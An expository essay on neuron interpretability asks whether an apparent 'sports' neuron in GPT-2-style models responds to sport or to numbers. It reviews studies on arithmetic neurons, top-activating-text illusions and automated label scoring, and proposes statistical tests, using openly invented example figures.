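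Very few neurons had a large effect on the answers. Llama 3 8B still answered accurately when the team kept only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, in the middle and late layers and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. Neuron 12,439 in layer 24, for example, is highly active on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of answers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the numbers is even, when the result has a particular final digit, or when both numbers are the same.

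The team used a simple test to decide whether a neuron followed a rule of this kind. If k sums fit the rule, they took the k sums on which the neuron was most active and calculated

match = (sums in both groups) / k

For rules about the answer, the team first multiplied the neuron's activation by its effect on the correct answer. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the match was at least 0.6. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91 per cent followed at least one rule. This standard is fairly loose, because up to 40 per cent of a neuron's strongest sums could break the rule and the team tried many rules on each neuron.

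Silencing neurons gave better evidence that the rules mattered. When the team silenced all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell from about 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than on sums that didn't fit it. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because each sum fits several rules, so other neurons still supported the right answer.

These neurons respond to more than the numbers in the text. The team recorded them at the equals sign rather than at a number, and many of them respond to a result that hasn't appeared yet. Roughly 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation, so a neuron that matters when the model subtracts 68 from 226 may not matter when it adds them. There is also no particular reason to expect that neuron to be active on a match report that contains both numbers.

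*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found a similar result when GPT-2 had to predict a year later than a given start year. The effects of some neurons in layer 10 depended on the start year, so these neurons responded to a number earlier in the text. One neuron lowered the probability of every year when the start year fell in roughly the last decade of the century, where few correct answers remain. Another had no effect for start years ending in about 10 to 50, but affected the predictions in a distinct pattern for the rest. The model's overall preference for later years was clearest when the researchers combined the top 100 or 200 of the layer's 3,072 neurons.

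### Expected numbers and effects on the output

A neuron can also affect which numbers the model predicts. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, a study of neurons with counterparts in separately trained models, describes one that lowers the probability of every whole number from 1700 to 2050 and another that raises it. This range covers most years in ordinary writing.

The researchers worked this out from the model's weights. When a neuron is active, it adds its activation multiplied by a fixed list of output weights, w_out, to the current token's vector. Each possible next token t also has a vector of its own, u_t. The neuron's direct effect on the score for t is approximately

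effect on t = activation × (u_t · w_out)

If u_t · w_out is strongly negative for "1970", "1971" and other years, the neuron makes years less likely whenever its activation is positive. But this calculation doesn't show which texts activate the neuron, because w_out doesn't affect the activation.

The researchers found that neurons that suppress a set of tokens, such as years, were active far more often when the next token belonged to that set. This is almost the reverse of what one might expect, which is that a neuron that suppresses years would be active where a year would be out of place. The researchers suggest that year-suppressing neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines them with neurons that promote years to better estimate how likely a year is.

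If so, the year-suppressing neuron responds to the expectation of a number. It might be active on the final "in" of "They last won the title in", so the texts that activate it most could include a lot of sports history.

A neuron can also have a large effect on numerical answers without being a number neuron. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked models to pick a number from a range. They searched Qwen3-4B for a neuron that affected how often it chose 17 and selected neuron 8,172 in layer 29. Setting this neuron's activation to zero raised the share of replies that were 17 from 0.02 to 0.77 on 16 new wordings of the request for a number between 1 and 40. Silencing any one of 100 random neurons with output weights of similar size raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003.

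The effect was strong, and Huang and Liu found neurons with similar effects in two related models. In two others, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, no single neuron met their criterion. When they tested the Qwen3-4B neuron on some other tasks, including arithmetic and copying, the answers remained correct. They note that this doesn't prove the neuron is specific to numbers. It may also be active in conversations that have nothing to do with numbers, since they chose it for its effect on one kind of answer.

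### Dollar signs, dates and names

Some neurons respond to numbers along with other things that often appear near them. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined the neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. One of them, N2600, which Balogh labels "concrete reference", fires on dollar signs, dates and names, but rarely on abstract adjectives such as "natural" and "social".

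N2600 fires on dates, names and dollar signs. It is neither purely a number neuron nor a topic neuron in the ordinary sense, because names and dollar signs aren't numbers, and dates and names occur in writing about almost anything. But match reports contain many dates and names, so N2600 could be mistaken for a sports neuron or a number neuron.

N2600 also fires on 79.2 per cent of all tokens, so it is far from selective. That figure depends on Balogh's unusual definition of firing, which counts any activation more than 0.1 away from zero in either direction. With GELU, a neuron therefore also counts as firing when its pre-activation is between about −1.5 and −0.25, even though its activation is negative. Balogh checked other thresholds, but only for how groups of neurons fire together, not for what N2600 responds to. We would need the size and sign of N2600's activations to know whether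 it is strongly active on dates or just not close to zero.

The label is also based on one kind of writing. Balogh notes that his descriptions of N2600 and similar neurons may not hold for dialogue, code or legal text. The same may be true of N2928, another neuron in the layer, which fires on ordinals such as "third", lists and parallel phrases. Sports reports contain many ordinals, but N2928 appears to respond more to sequence than to quantity.

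### From sums to news articles

A neuron that responds to numbers in a sum may not respond to them in a news article. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, studied this using whole vectors instead of single neurons. They trained a classifier to distinguish sums from ordinary language in three models, using the vector at the last token of each text. Some sums were written in words, such as "three times one minus two equals?", and some of the ordinary language consisted of questions with numerical answers, such as the atomic number of hydrogen. For Gemma 2 9B, the model whose results they describe in most detail, the classifier was correct on every test example at every layer after the initial token vectors.

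They then gave the classifier word problems from a school-level maths test. These problems need arithmetic, but the classifier classed them all as language at every layer. It therefore classed arithmetic in a story differently from arithmetic in an equation, so results from sums may not apply to sports reports.

Perfect separation doesn't prove that the two tasks use different neurons. A classifier could also perfectly separate numerals from written-out sums, and general text from questions with numerical answers, so perfect separation is evidently common between different types of text. Two vectors can fall on opposite sides of a boundary even when many of the same neurons are active in both. Kisako and colleagues didn't silence any part of the model, so they can't say which parts either task needs.

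A larger gap in the evidence concerns how many numbers a passage contains. A neuron that tracked this would be more active late in a paragraph of results than late in a paragraph about a manager's childhood, even at the same word. GPT-2 could in principle compute such a quantity. Attention weights add up to one, so if an attention step spread its weight evenly over the text so far, it would produce an average over those tokens. If each number added the same trace to that average, the size of the trace would be proportional to

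number density at token t = (numbers up to t) / t

A later neuron could respond to this trace at any word.

None of the experiments on sums, counting or tuning curves could detect a "words around numbers" neuron, because they hardly varied the proportion of numbers in the text. Two of the four tokens in each of Nikankin and colleagues' sums are numbers. Teplica's sequences consist entirely of numbers, and each of Wu and colleagues' prompts contains exactly one. The studies of GPT-2 on ordinary text did include passages with many numbers and passages with few, but they described each neuron by the tokens on which it was active or the tokens it made more or less likely. Nobody in this work compared a neuron's activation on the same word in news passages with different amounts of numbers, which would be needed to show that the neuron responds to words around numbers.

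## Why the highest-activating texts and their labels do not settle it

To tell whether a neuron responds to a topic such as sports or to numbers, people usually read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model read them and write a label. Neither method works well here, because numbers are so common in sports writing.

### How often numbers occur

Linguists have counted numbers in large collections of text, though mostly in broader categories than sport. In *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023) found more than 1.7 million numbers in the 100-million-word British National Corpus, or roughly one in every 60 words. Written texts that aim to inform contained more numbers than fiction. In the news corpus that *MINT* (2021) describes, 44 per cent of the sentences in hard news contained numerals, compared with 18 to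 26 per cent in the other kinds of text, which included soft news and satire.

Almost all match reports seem to contain numbers. *Template-free Data-to-Text Generation of Finnish Sports News* (2019) paired ice-hockey reports with the statistics of the games. Nearly every report gave the final result, and the average report mentioned 3.1 goals. Player profiles and stories about a club's owners may contain far fewer numbers, so numbers are probably less common in sports writing as a whole.

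Longer passages are also more likely to contain a number. If 20 per cent of sentences contain a numeral, and each sentence is independent of the others, 67 per cent of five-sentence passages contain at least one. If 44 per cent of sentences do, as in hard news, the figure rises to 94 per cent. This weakens the evidence that the neuron responds to numbers from the observation in the Neuronpedia exchange that all of its texts seemed to contain one.

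The rate also depends on what counts as a number. Woodin and colleagues found that writers mostly use words for 1 to 9 and numerals for 10 to 999,999. A search for digits would therefore miss many small counts, such as "three goals".

### Two invented examples

These counts don't give a rate for sports writing in general, so the rates in the following examples are invented.

Suppose a neuron responds only to passages dense with numbers, whatever their subject. In a collection of 10,000 passages, 5 per cent are about sport. Thirty per cent of the sports passages are dense with numbers, compared with 1 per cent of the rest.

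| Subject | Passages | Dense with numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 500 | 150 |
| Everything else | 9,500 | 95 |

Of the 245 passages that activate the neuron, 150 (61 per cent) are about sport. Someone who read 20 of the 245 at random would find about 12 sports passages and could easily call this a sports neuron, although it doesn't respond to sport. If 3 per cent of the passages on other subjects were dense with numbers, sport's share would fall to 34 per cent.

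The list of highest-activating texts still carries some information, but it is not a random sample of the neuron's passages. If 61 per cent of those passages are about sport, 20 random ones would all be about sport less than once in 10,000 tries, so a random list containing only sport would be strong evidence against the idea that the neuron responds to dense numbers. But a neuron for dense numbers could have only sport at the top of its list if the densest passages are tables of basketball statistics, or no sport if they are price lists.

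Suppose a neuron responds only to sport, and 90 per cent of sports passages contain a number. The chance that 20 of its highest-activating texts all contain a number is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. For five texts, it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If the neuron is most active on match reports, and 98 per cent of those contain a number, the chance for 20 texts rises to 67 per cent.

### The same neuron in different corpora

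Both examples use a single collection of texts, and changing the collection can change what a neuron appears to respond to. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with BERT, a 2018 Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They took one 768-entry vector per sentence from the model's last layer and called each entry a neuron. These are different from the feed-forward neurons that Neuronpedia lists for GPT-2.

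The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with dates. One was about the English football club Everton and its plans for a 55,000-seat stadium, and others were about a fighter pilot in 1940 and the rock band Queen. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had seen only the Everton sentence could have proposed that the neuron responds to sport or to numbers, but neither explanation fits the sentences from the novels.

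To find out how common this was, the Google team had two people look for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the ten were top sentences or random ones. Both people found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of top sentences, but in only 14 per cent of the random sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The patterns also depended on what each corpus contained. Wikipedia produced patterns such as sporting events, Olympic facts and measurements, while the novels produced patterns such as flirtation and medieval Europe.

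The team explained this by where sentences lie in the space of vectors. Different corpora occupy different regions, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar. A neuron's top sentences in a corpus often come from one small neighbourhood, so they have something in common even if the neuron doesn't respond to it in general. When the team used random directions instead of neurons, 82 per cent of the sets of top sentences showed a pattern, about the same as for neurons. A consistent set of top texts is therefore poor evidence that a neuron has a simple meaning.

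The finding concerns whole sentences and mainly BERT's last layer, so it may apply less strongly to GPT-2. A more varied corpus should also make the illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) makes this argument for The Pile, which combines many smaller collections, but concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text. That could happen with a sports neuron if its top texts all came from news sites.

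Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several corpora. They also looked beyond the top sentences by sorting each corpus by a neuron's activation, dividing it into fifths, and checking whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one fifth to the next. Within a single corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed a steady trend, compared with 1.7 per cent expected by chance. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four corpora, but chance would produce that far less often, so some neurons do track the same words across the four corpora.

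Dividing a whole corpus into fifths by activation would be too coarse for a neuron that is active on only 5 per cent of texts, because all of those texts would fall into the top fifth. For sparse-autoencoder features, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) divides only the nonzero activations into quarters, then gives the language model that writes the label up to ten top examples and five from each quarter. A GPT-2 neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so researchers would have to choose a threshold for counting the neuron as active before they could use this method.

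Texts that activate the sports neuron moderately can help show what it responds to. If sport and numbers each activate it separately, the top texts will contain both, but the moderately activating texts should include share prices and number-free stories about players. If the neuron requires both, neither kind of text should activate it at all. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labelled the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from top texts only. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, they acknowledge that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on weaker activations that their labels might not describe.

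### How a language model writes and scores a label

In 2023, OpenAI published a method for labelling GPT-2's neurons that starts with the texts that activate each neuron most. GPT-4 receives these texts as a list of tokens, each with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation. A separate run of GPT-4, the simulator, then uses the explanation to predict the activation at every token in some texts, without access to the real activations. Each prediction is the average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that GPT-4 assigns to each.

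The explanation's score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a, over all tokens in all the texts:

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means they are unrelated. The scoring texts include random ones as well as the highest-activating ones. Choi and colleagues, who use a similar method, explain that this penalises broad labels, because a label that fits everything leads the simulator to predict activity on the random texts too.

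OpenAI's team also revised explanations by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples, running these through GPT-2, and having the explanations rewritten based on the activations. For the label "sports", a useful counterexample would be a story about a player, with no numbers in it. Revision improved the scores, but OpenAI still reported that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the average score for neurons in layer 10 was 0.147.

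Scores can separate labels that describe different tokens. For one neuron in Llama, Choi and colleagues' system produced five candidate labels, including capital letters such as "A" and "B", technical terms, and word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The word-fragment label scored 0.86, and the next best scored 0.28. "Sports" and "numbers" are harder to separate because they often describe the same texts.

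### Why "sports" and "numbers" can both score well

Suppose researchers score a neuron on five top texts and five random ones, each 100 tokens long. The top texts are all match reports, and 20 tokens in each are numerals. The random texts are about other subjects, and each contains two numerals. For simplicity, assume that the neuron's activation is 1 where it responds and 0 elsewhere, and that the simulator follows each label perfectly.

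| What the neuron responds to | Score for "sports" | Score for "text full of numbers" | Score for "numerals" | Score for "numerals in sports reports" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Text full of numbers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Numerals | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Numerals in sports reports | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A neuron for sports and a neuron for text full of numbers have identical scores under every label, because the two descriptions apply to the same tokens in these ten texts. The score distinguishes a neuron that is active throughout a passage from one that is active only on numerals. But it hardly distinguishes a neuron for numerals in general from one for numerals in sports reports, because the two differ only on the ten numerals in the random texts. Even the poor matches, at 0.29 and 0.33, are well above the average score for layer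 10.

Random texts seldom distinguish the label "sports" from the label "text full of numbers". At the invented rates from earlier, 4.45 per cent of passages are about sport or dense with numbers, but not both. The chance that five random texts include at least one of these is about 20 per cent, so the two labels would usually receive the same score.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, make a similar point with years. If a neuron responds only to "2000", the label "years 2000 and 2001" is half wrong. Few texts in a large corpus contain "2001", so a random sample of five will probably include none of them, and the label can still score perfectly.

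A simulator can also score well just by recognising the top texts. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's release for GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The files list the top texts first. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity on the first five texts and none on the rest scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, which did use the label. Chen devised this rule after seeing the data, so 0.227 may be somewhat inflated. Still, it shows how much of a score can come from telling top texts from random ones, which a simulator can do with either "sports" or "numbers" as the label.

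Chen splits the score into the two parts at issue:

score = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

r_b is the correlation between each text's average prediction and its average activation. r_w is the correlation within texts, after subtracting those averages. η² is the share of the variation in activation that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. Every token in a match report belongs to the same topic, but only some tokens are numerals, so r_w can help to tell "sports" from "numerals". It is no help in telling "sports" from "text full of numbers", because both labels apply to whole passages.

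OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that high-scoring explanations could fail badly on unfamiliar kinds of text because they were "simply describing a correlation".

### Testing labels more strictly

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose labels had scored at least 0.8. Only about 1,700 of some 300,000 neurons had labels that scored that high. The team used GPT-3.5 to list words and phrases that fit each label, then put these into sentences and checked whether the listed words and phrases activated the neuron. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether those words fit the label.

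On average, 64 per cent of the words that fit a label activated the neuron, and 50 per cent of the words that activated the neuron fit its label. The combined F1 score was 0.56, while random pairings of labels and neurons scored zero. The labels were therefore informative, but they were wrong often enough that a label alone shouldn't decide a close case. OpenAI's scores didn't help identify the accurate labels, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 scores were high, which makes a correlation harder to detect, but a researcher choosing between two high-scoring labels would also have only high scores to compare.

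The label for one neuron was "years, specifically four-digit years". The neuron was active on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, but not on "2003" in another sentence, and it was also active in a sentence about redesigning a website. A label can be right that a neuron responds to numbers but wrong about which ones.

The team also tested whether neurons with a given kind of label affected the model's answers, for example when it had to convert miles into kilometres. They replaced the activations of groups of neurons with values from other prompts. For most concepts, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as random ones. The exception was neurons labelled as responding to numbers, which had more effect than random neurons, though far less than neurons the team chose by measuring their response to numbers directly. Labels about numbers may therefore be somewhat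 more reliable than most. They are also common, making up 13 per cent of the explanations.

*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) runs a similar test on image networks. It builds inputs from the concept in a neuron's label and checks whether the neuron responds to them.

Much of the newer work tests labels for sparse-autoencoder features, but the methods would also work for neurons. In detection, a language model uses the label to predict whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the model predicts whether marked tokens in a passage fit the label. Purity tests whether a feature's highest activations belong only to the concept in its label. Purity is the most relevant of the three to the sports neuron, because share prices among the neuron's highest-activating texts would lower the purity of "sports".

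These tests have weaknesses too. Chen examined stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia for 500 features in GPT-2 Small. In 91 per cent of the active examples, the strongest token was exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time, averaged over active and inactive examples, whereas the language models that read the labels were right 83.8 per cent of the time. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. When the marks on the inactive examples were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy fell to 88.0 per cent, and its lead over the language models could have been due to chance. There is also little sign that the language models used this rule, since they rarely gave the same answer in the few cases where it was wrong.

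Chen recommends comparing each score with that of the best rule that ignores the label, and with the score for a label taken from another feature. On ordinary passages without the position cue, one simulator scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so labels do help to predict activity. But shuffling labels is a weak test for the sports neuron, because "sports" would score higher than a random label such as "legal terms" even if the neuron responded only to numbers. A better control would be to score "sports" and "numbers" on the same texts.

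Those texts would need to be numerous. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

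A reliability near 1 means a feature keeps roughly the same score each time. In Pythia-160M, the smaller of their two models, the reliability of simulation scores was 0.86 when they reworded the labels, 0.57 when they changed the model that wrote them, and about zero when they drew new example texts from the same corpus. Detection scores were more stable overall, but their reliability across new draws was only 0.18.

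Scores also differed between corpora, even between two general collections of web text. Some of the variation across corpora may be real, since a feature that responds to web articles should score differently on code. The study compared scores across features rather than competing labels for one feature, and testing both labels on the same texts should remove some of the noise. Even so, a small lead for "sports" over "numbers" on one sample of 10 or 25 texts would be very weak evidence that the neuron responds to sports.

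Choosing harder examples may help more than drawing extra random ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* has two language models test each other's labels, using both random passages where a feature is inactive and passages where it is inactive but a similar feature is active. For the sports neuron, the equivalent of the second kind would be passages that activate a known number neuron but not the sports neuron. If a tester given the label "numbers" predicts that the sports neuron is active on these passages, the label is too broad.

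People can use good labels accurately. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts read labels for 30 features and judged whether each would be active on a given passage. Their combined judgement was right in 27 cases, and all three mistakes were active passages they judged inactive. But the researchers chose the 30 features from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result doesn't apply to a typical feature. The experts also didn't compare competing labels. They could do just as well with the label "sports" for a number neuron if every active passage were a match report.

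### Features labelled with sports, numbers or both

One sparse-autoencoder feature on Neuronpedia, number 82,437 in layer 34 of Google's Gemma-2-27B, has two labels, one for each side of the dispute. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "sports leagues and tournaments", while o4-mini described it as sensitive to numeric tokens, especially multi-digit numbers such as years, scores and statistics.

Neuronpedia lists no activations for the feature, so readers can't check either label against the texts. The tokens the feature makes more likely include "absolute", "looking", "bell" and fragments of Vietnamese, none of which has an obvious connection to sport or numbers.

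The feature's density counts against the broader reading of the number label. The feature is active on one token in 20,000 (0.005 per cent), whereas roughly one word in 60 in the British National Corpus is a number. The texts are different, and words are not tokens, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 300 times. If the feature responds to numbers, it must respond to a very small subset of them. "Sports leagues and tournaments" may also be too broad, since mentions of leagues and tournaments probably make up more than one token in 20,000.

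Other labels mention both sport and numbers. GPT-4o mini labelled feature 2,916 in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small "numerical statistics related to sports performance". An older, broader label from GPT-3.5-turbo describes quantities related to achievements, such as goals scored, points earned or the number of times someone did something.

The words this feature promotes somewhat support the broader label. Neuronpedia lists "consecutive", "apiece", "assists", "successive", "percent", "fewer" and "strokes". Most commonly follow a number, as in "three consecutive wins" or "12 assists", so the feature may be active on the number and help predict the next word. "Assists" and "strokes" are typical of sport, but "percent" and "fewer" are common in many kinds of writing. Neuronpedia lists no activations for this feature either, so readers can't check which texts activate it.

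A feature in layer 10 of the smaller Gemma-2B has a similar label, "numerical data or statistics related to sports events". The tokens it promotes, which include "panama" and "Mahomet", fit neither the numerical nor the sports part of the label. Neuronpedia again lists no activations.

These combined labels do not show that a feature responds only when sport and numbers occur together, because a language model given match reports full of scores could write "sports statistics" even if the feature responded to sport alone or to numbers alone. The wording is also vague. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations and pointed out that such labels have no clear boundary. For example, "numerical statistics related to sports performance" might cover a player's salary, a stadium's capacity or the year of a club's last title, and two people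 testing the label could reasonably disagree about all three.

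## Comparing sports and numbers in ordinary text

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly may all combine sport with numbers, but a large random sample of ordinary text also includes passages with only one of the two, such as a profile of a swimmer's childhood or a report on share prices. Researchers can use these passages to tell whether the neuron responds to sport or to numbers, without writing new text.

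To test whether a neuron responds to sports or to numbers, researchers would first draw passages at random, without looking at the neuron's activations, and label each one as sports or not. They would then run the passages through the model and record, at every token, the neuron's activation and how many numbers have already appeared. If the neuron responds to the topic, it should be more active in sports passages than in others at tokens with the same number count. If it responds to earlier numbers, its activation should change with the count both within sports passages and within the others.

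This count tests only one of the three meanings of "words around numbers". To test the others, researchers would need to record whether the token is itself a number and how much probability the model assigns to a number coming next.

The count of numbers also rises as a passage goes on, so a neuron that responds to a token's position could appear to respond to numbers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* reports neurons that depend on position, and *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) found that many of the top-ranked neurons in translation models track a word's position in the sentence. Counting only the numbers in a recent window, such as the previous 50 tokens, would reduce this problem. Similarly, a neuron that responds to a word common in sports writing could appear to respond to sports as a topic. The most common type of neuron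 in *Universal Neurons* responds to one particular word or part of a word. Comparing activations on the same common word, such as "the", in sports and in other writing would help separate the effects of vocabulary and topic.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's activation averages 4.0 in passages with numbers and 0.5 in passages without them, whatever the topic, and that 80 per cent of sports passages contain numbers, compared with 30 per cent of other passages. These figures are invented.

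| Topic | Average with numbers | Average without numbers | Share with numbers | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 4.0 | 0.5 | 80% | 3.30 |
| Everything else | 4.0 | 0.5 | 30% | 1.55 |

The neuron's average activation is 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 3.3 on sports passages and 0.3 × 4.0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.55 on other passages. Whatever the topic, it averages 4.0 on passages with numbers and 0.5 on passages without them. The sports average is about twice as high only because 80% of sports passages contain numbers, compared with 30% of other passages.

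With real text, there would be a separate gap for each number count n. Researchers can combine these gaps into one figure:

adjusted gap = Σ wₙ · (sports average at n − other average at n)

Here wₙ is the share of sports tokens that have n numbers before them. In the example, the raw gap is 1.75 and the adjusted gap is zero.

The raw averages are less misleading for a neuron that responds only to sport. Suppose it averages 4.0 in sports passages and 0.5 elsewhere, and 5 per cent of all passages are about sport. It would average 0.93 in passages with numbers and 0.55 in passages without. The gap is small because only 12 per cent of the passages with numbers are about sport.

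Some published comparisons use raw averages. Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (*Decodable But Not Detachable*, 2026) compared four academic subject areas in three models. They calculated each subject's share of a neuron's activity by dividing the neuron's average activity on that subject, ignoring signs, by the sum of its averages on all four. A neuron equally active on all four subjects would have a share of 25 per cent for each. None of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60 per cent, although a classifier could identify the subject from the models' activity more than 85 per cent of the time. When the categories were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, about 1 per cent of neurons had a share above 60 per cent.

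This suggests that neurons devoted to one subject are rare. But sport was not one of the subjects, and an average over every token could hide a neuron that is strongly active on only a few tokens. A high share also would not have proved that a neuron responds to a subject. The neuron in the example responds to numbers, but its sports share is 3.3 / (3.3 + 1.55), or 68 per cent. A neuron with no preference between two categories would have a share of 50 per cent.

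Researchers can also match each sports passage with a similar passage on another subject, instead of grouping passages. *Matching with Text Data* (2018) describes how to match documents. In one of its applications, matching patients on the text of doctors' notes made the treated and untreated groups of a medical study more alike. For the sports neuron, researchers could match passages on length and how many numbers they contain, but not on all their words, because the passage most similar to a report of a game would then be another such report, or something so close to sport that the comparison would show little.

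### Estimating both effects at once

A regression estimates the effects of topic and numbers together:

activation = γ₀ + γ₁S + γ₂N + γ₃SN + error

S is 1 in sports passages and 0 in other passages, and N is how many numbers have appeared. γ₀ is the expected activation in other passages when no number has appeared, and γ₁ is how much higher it is in sports passages at that point. γ₂ is the change in expected activation for each additional number in other passages, and γ₃ is how much larger that change is in sports passages. After n numbers, the difference in expected activation between sports and other passages is therefore γ₁ + γ₃n.

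The four accounts of the sports neuron lead to different coefficients. The coefficients below come from the same made-up weights as the earlier table of accounts, with N limited to 0 or 1.

| Account | γ₀ | γ₁ (sport) | γ₂ (numbers) | γ₃ (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic alone | −0.16 | 2.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers alone | −0.16 | 0 | 2.11 | 0 |
| Numbers within sports | 0.00 | −0.16 | −0.16 | 2.27 |
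| Separate causes | −0.16 | 2.11 | 2.11 | 0.93 |

GELU flattens values below zero, so the neuron with separate causes has a positive γ₃ even though either cause is enough to activate it. Showing that a neuron needs both sport and numbers therefore requires γ₁ and γ₂ close to zero as well as a positive γ₃. If researchers use the pre-activation instead, γ₃ is zero in all four rows, and the last two accounts differ only in γ₀, which equals the neuron's bias.

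The regression also assumes that each additional number changes the activation by the same amount, but a neuron could be most active after two or three numbers and less active in a long table. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, ranking neurons by a straight-line fit similarly missed those that respond most to mid-range numbers. Researchers can allow for such patterns by grouping the counts, for example into 0, 1–2, 3–5, and 6 or more, and estimating a separate coefficient for each group.

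### Choosing the comparison texts

The result also depends on what the non-sports passages are about. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a probe for politicians' names. If the other examples are random tokens, few will refer to people, so a neuron that responds to any person could be mistaken for a politician neuron. If the other examples are all names of non-politicians, a neuron that responds to anything political, such as "The Democratic Party", could be mistaken for one.

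Random web pages would be a poor comparison for sports reports, because a neuron that responds to numbers could be mistaken for a sports neuron. Comparing sports with finance reports would reveal that mistake, but it would not distinguish a sports neuron from one that responds to people winning and losing. The comparison texts should include several kinds of writing that resemble sports reports in different ways. Like sports reports, finance reports describe rises and falls, weather reports give measurements, and election results include names, winners and margins. Recipes contain many quantities but few names or past-tense verbs. A neuron that is active on sports reports and election results but not on recipes or finance reports may respond to contests.

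For some properties, Gurnee and colleagues drew half of the negative examples from a close alternative and half at random. To find neurons for the numerators of fractions, for example, they took half from denominators. In a sports test, half of the negative examples could be number-heavy passages on other subjects.

Researchers can also choose texts in which the usual relationship is reversed. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect a language model's false statements. True answers usually comply with the user's instructions, so a probe might be detecting compliance. In one test, the instruction was to answer in square brackets, but the true answer was "(13)" and the false one was "[11]". The researchers built similar tests for two other properties, and each of the eight existing probes they examined failed at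 least one of the three tests.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) also found that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on properties that merely accompany the one they are meant to detect.

A reversed test of the sports neuron would use sports passages with few numbers and other passages with many. If we swap the 80 and 30 per cent in the worked example, the number neuron averages 1.55 on sports passages and 3.3 on the others. A neuron that responds to sport would still be more active on the sports passages.

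### What precision and recall show about scope

Precision and recall can show whether a label is too broad or too narrow for a neuron. This example uses 10,000 passages, 5 per cent of them about sport, with the same invented rates of numbers as before. The scores below assume that each neuron is active exactly where its account predicts.

| Account | Precision for "sports" | Recall for "sports" | Precision for "numbers" | Recall for "numbers" |
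|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Numbers alone | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Numbers within sports | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Separate causes | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

A label with low precision is too narrow or covers only one of several causes of the neuron's activity. If recall is low, the neuron is inactive on many texts that fit the label, so the label is too broad. For example, a neuron that responds only to numbers in sports text has perfect precision but incomplete recall under both "sports" and "numbers", because each label is too broad.

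Gurnee and colleagues found both patterns among neurons for verbs in Pythia 6.9B. One neuron had high recall but low precision for passive verbs, because it was active on all of them but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another had high precision but low recall for verbs in general, because it was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passives. They conclude that we shouldn't expect a model's categories to match familiar human ones. Similarly, an apparent sports neuron might respond to contests with a score, including quiz shows and elections but not mountaineering.

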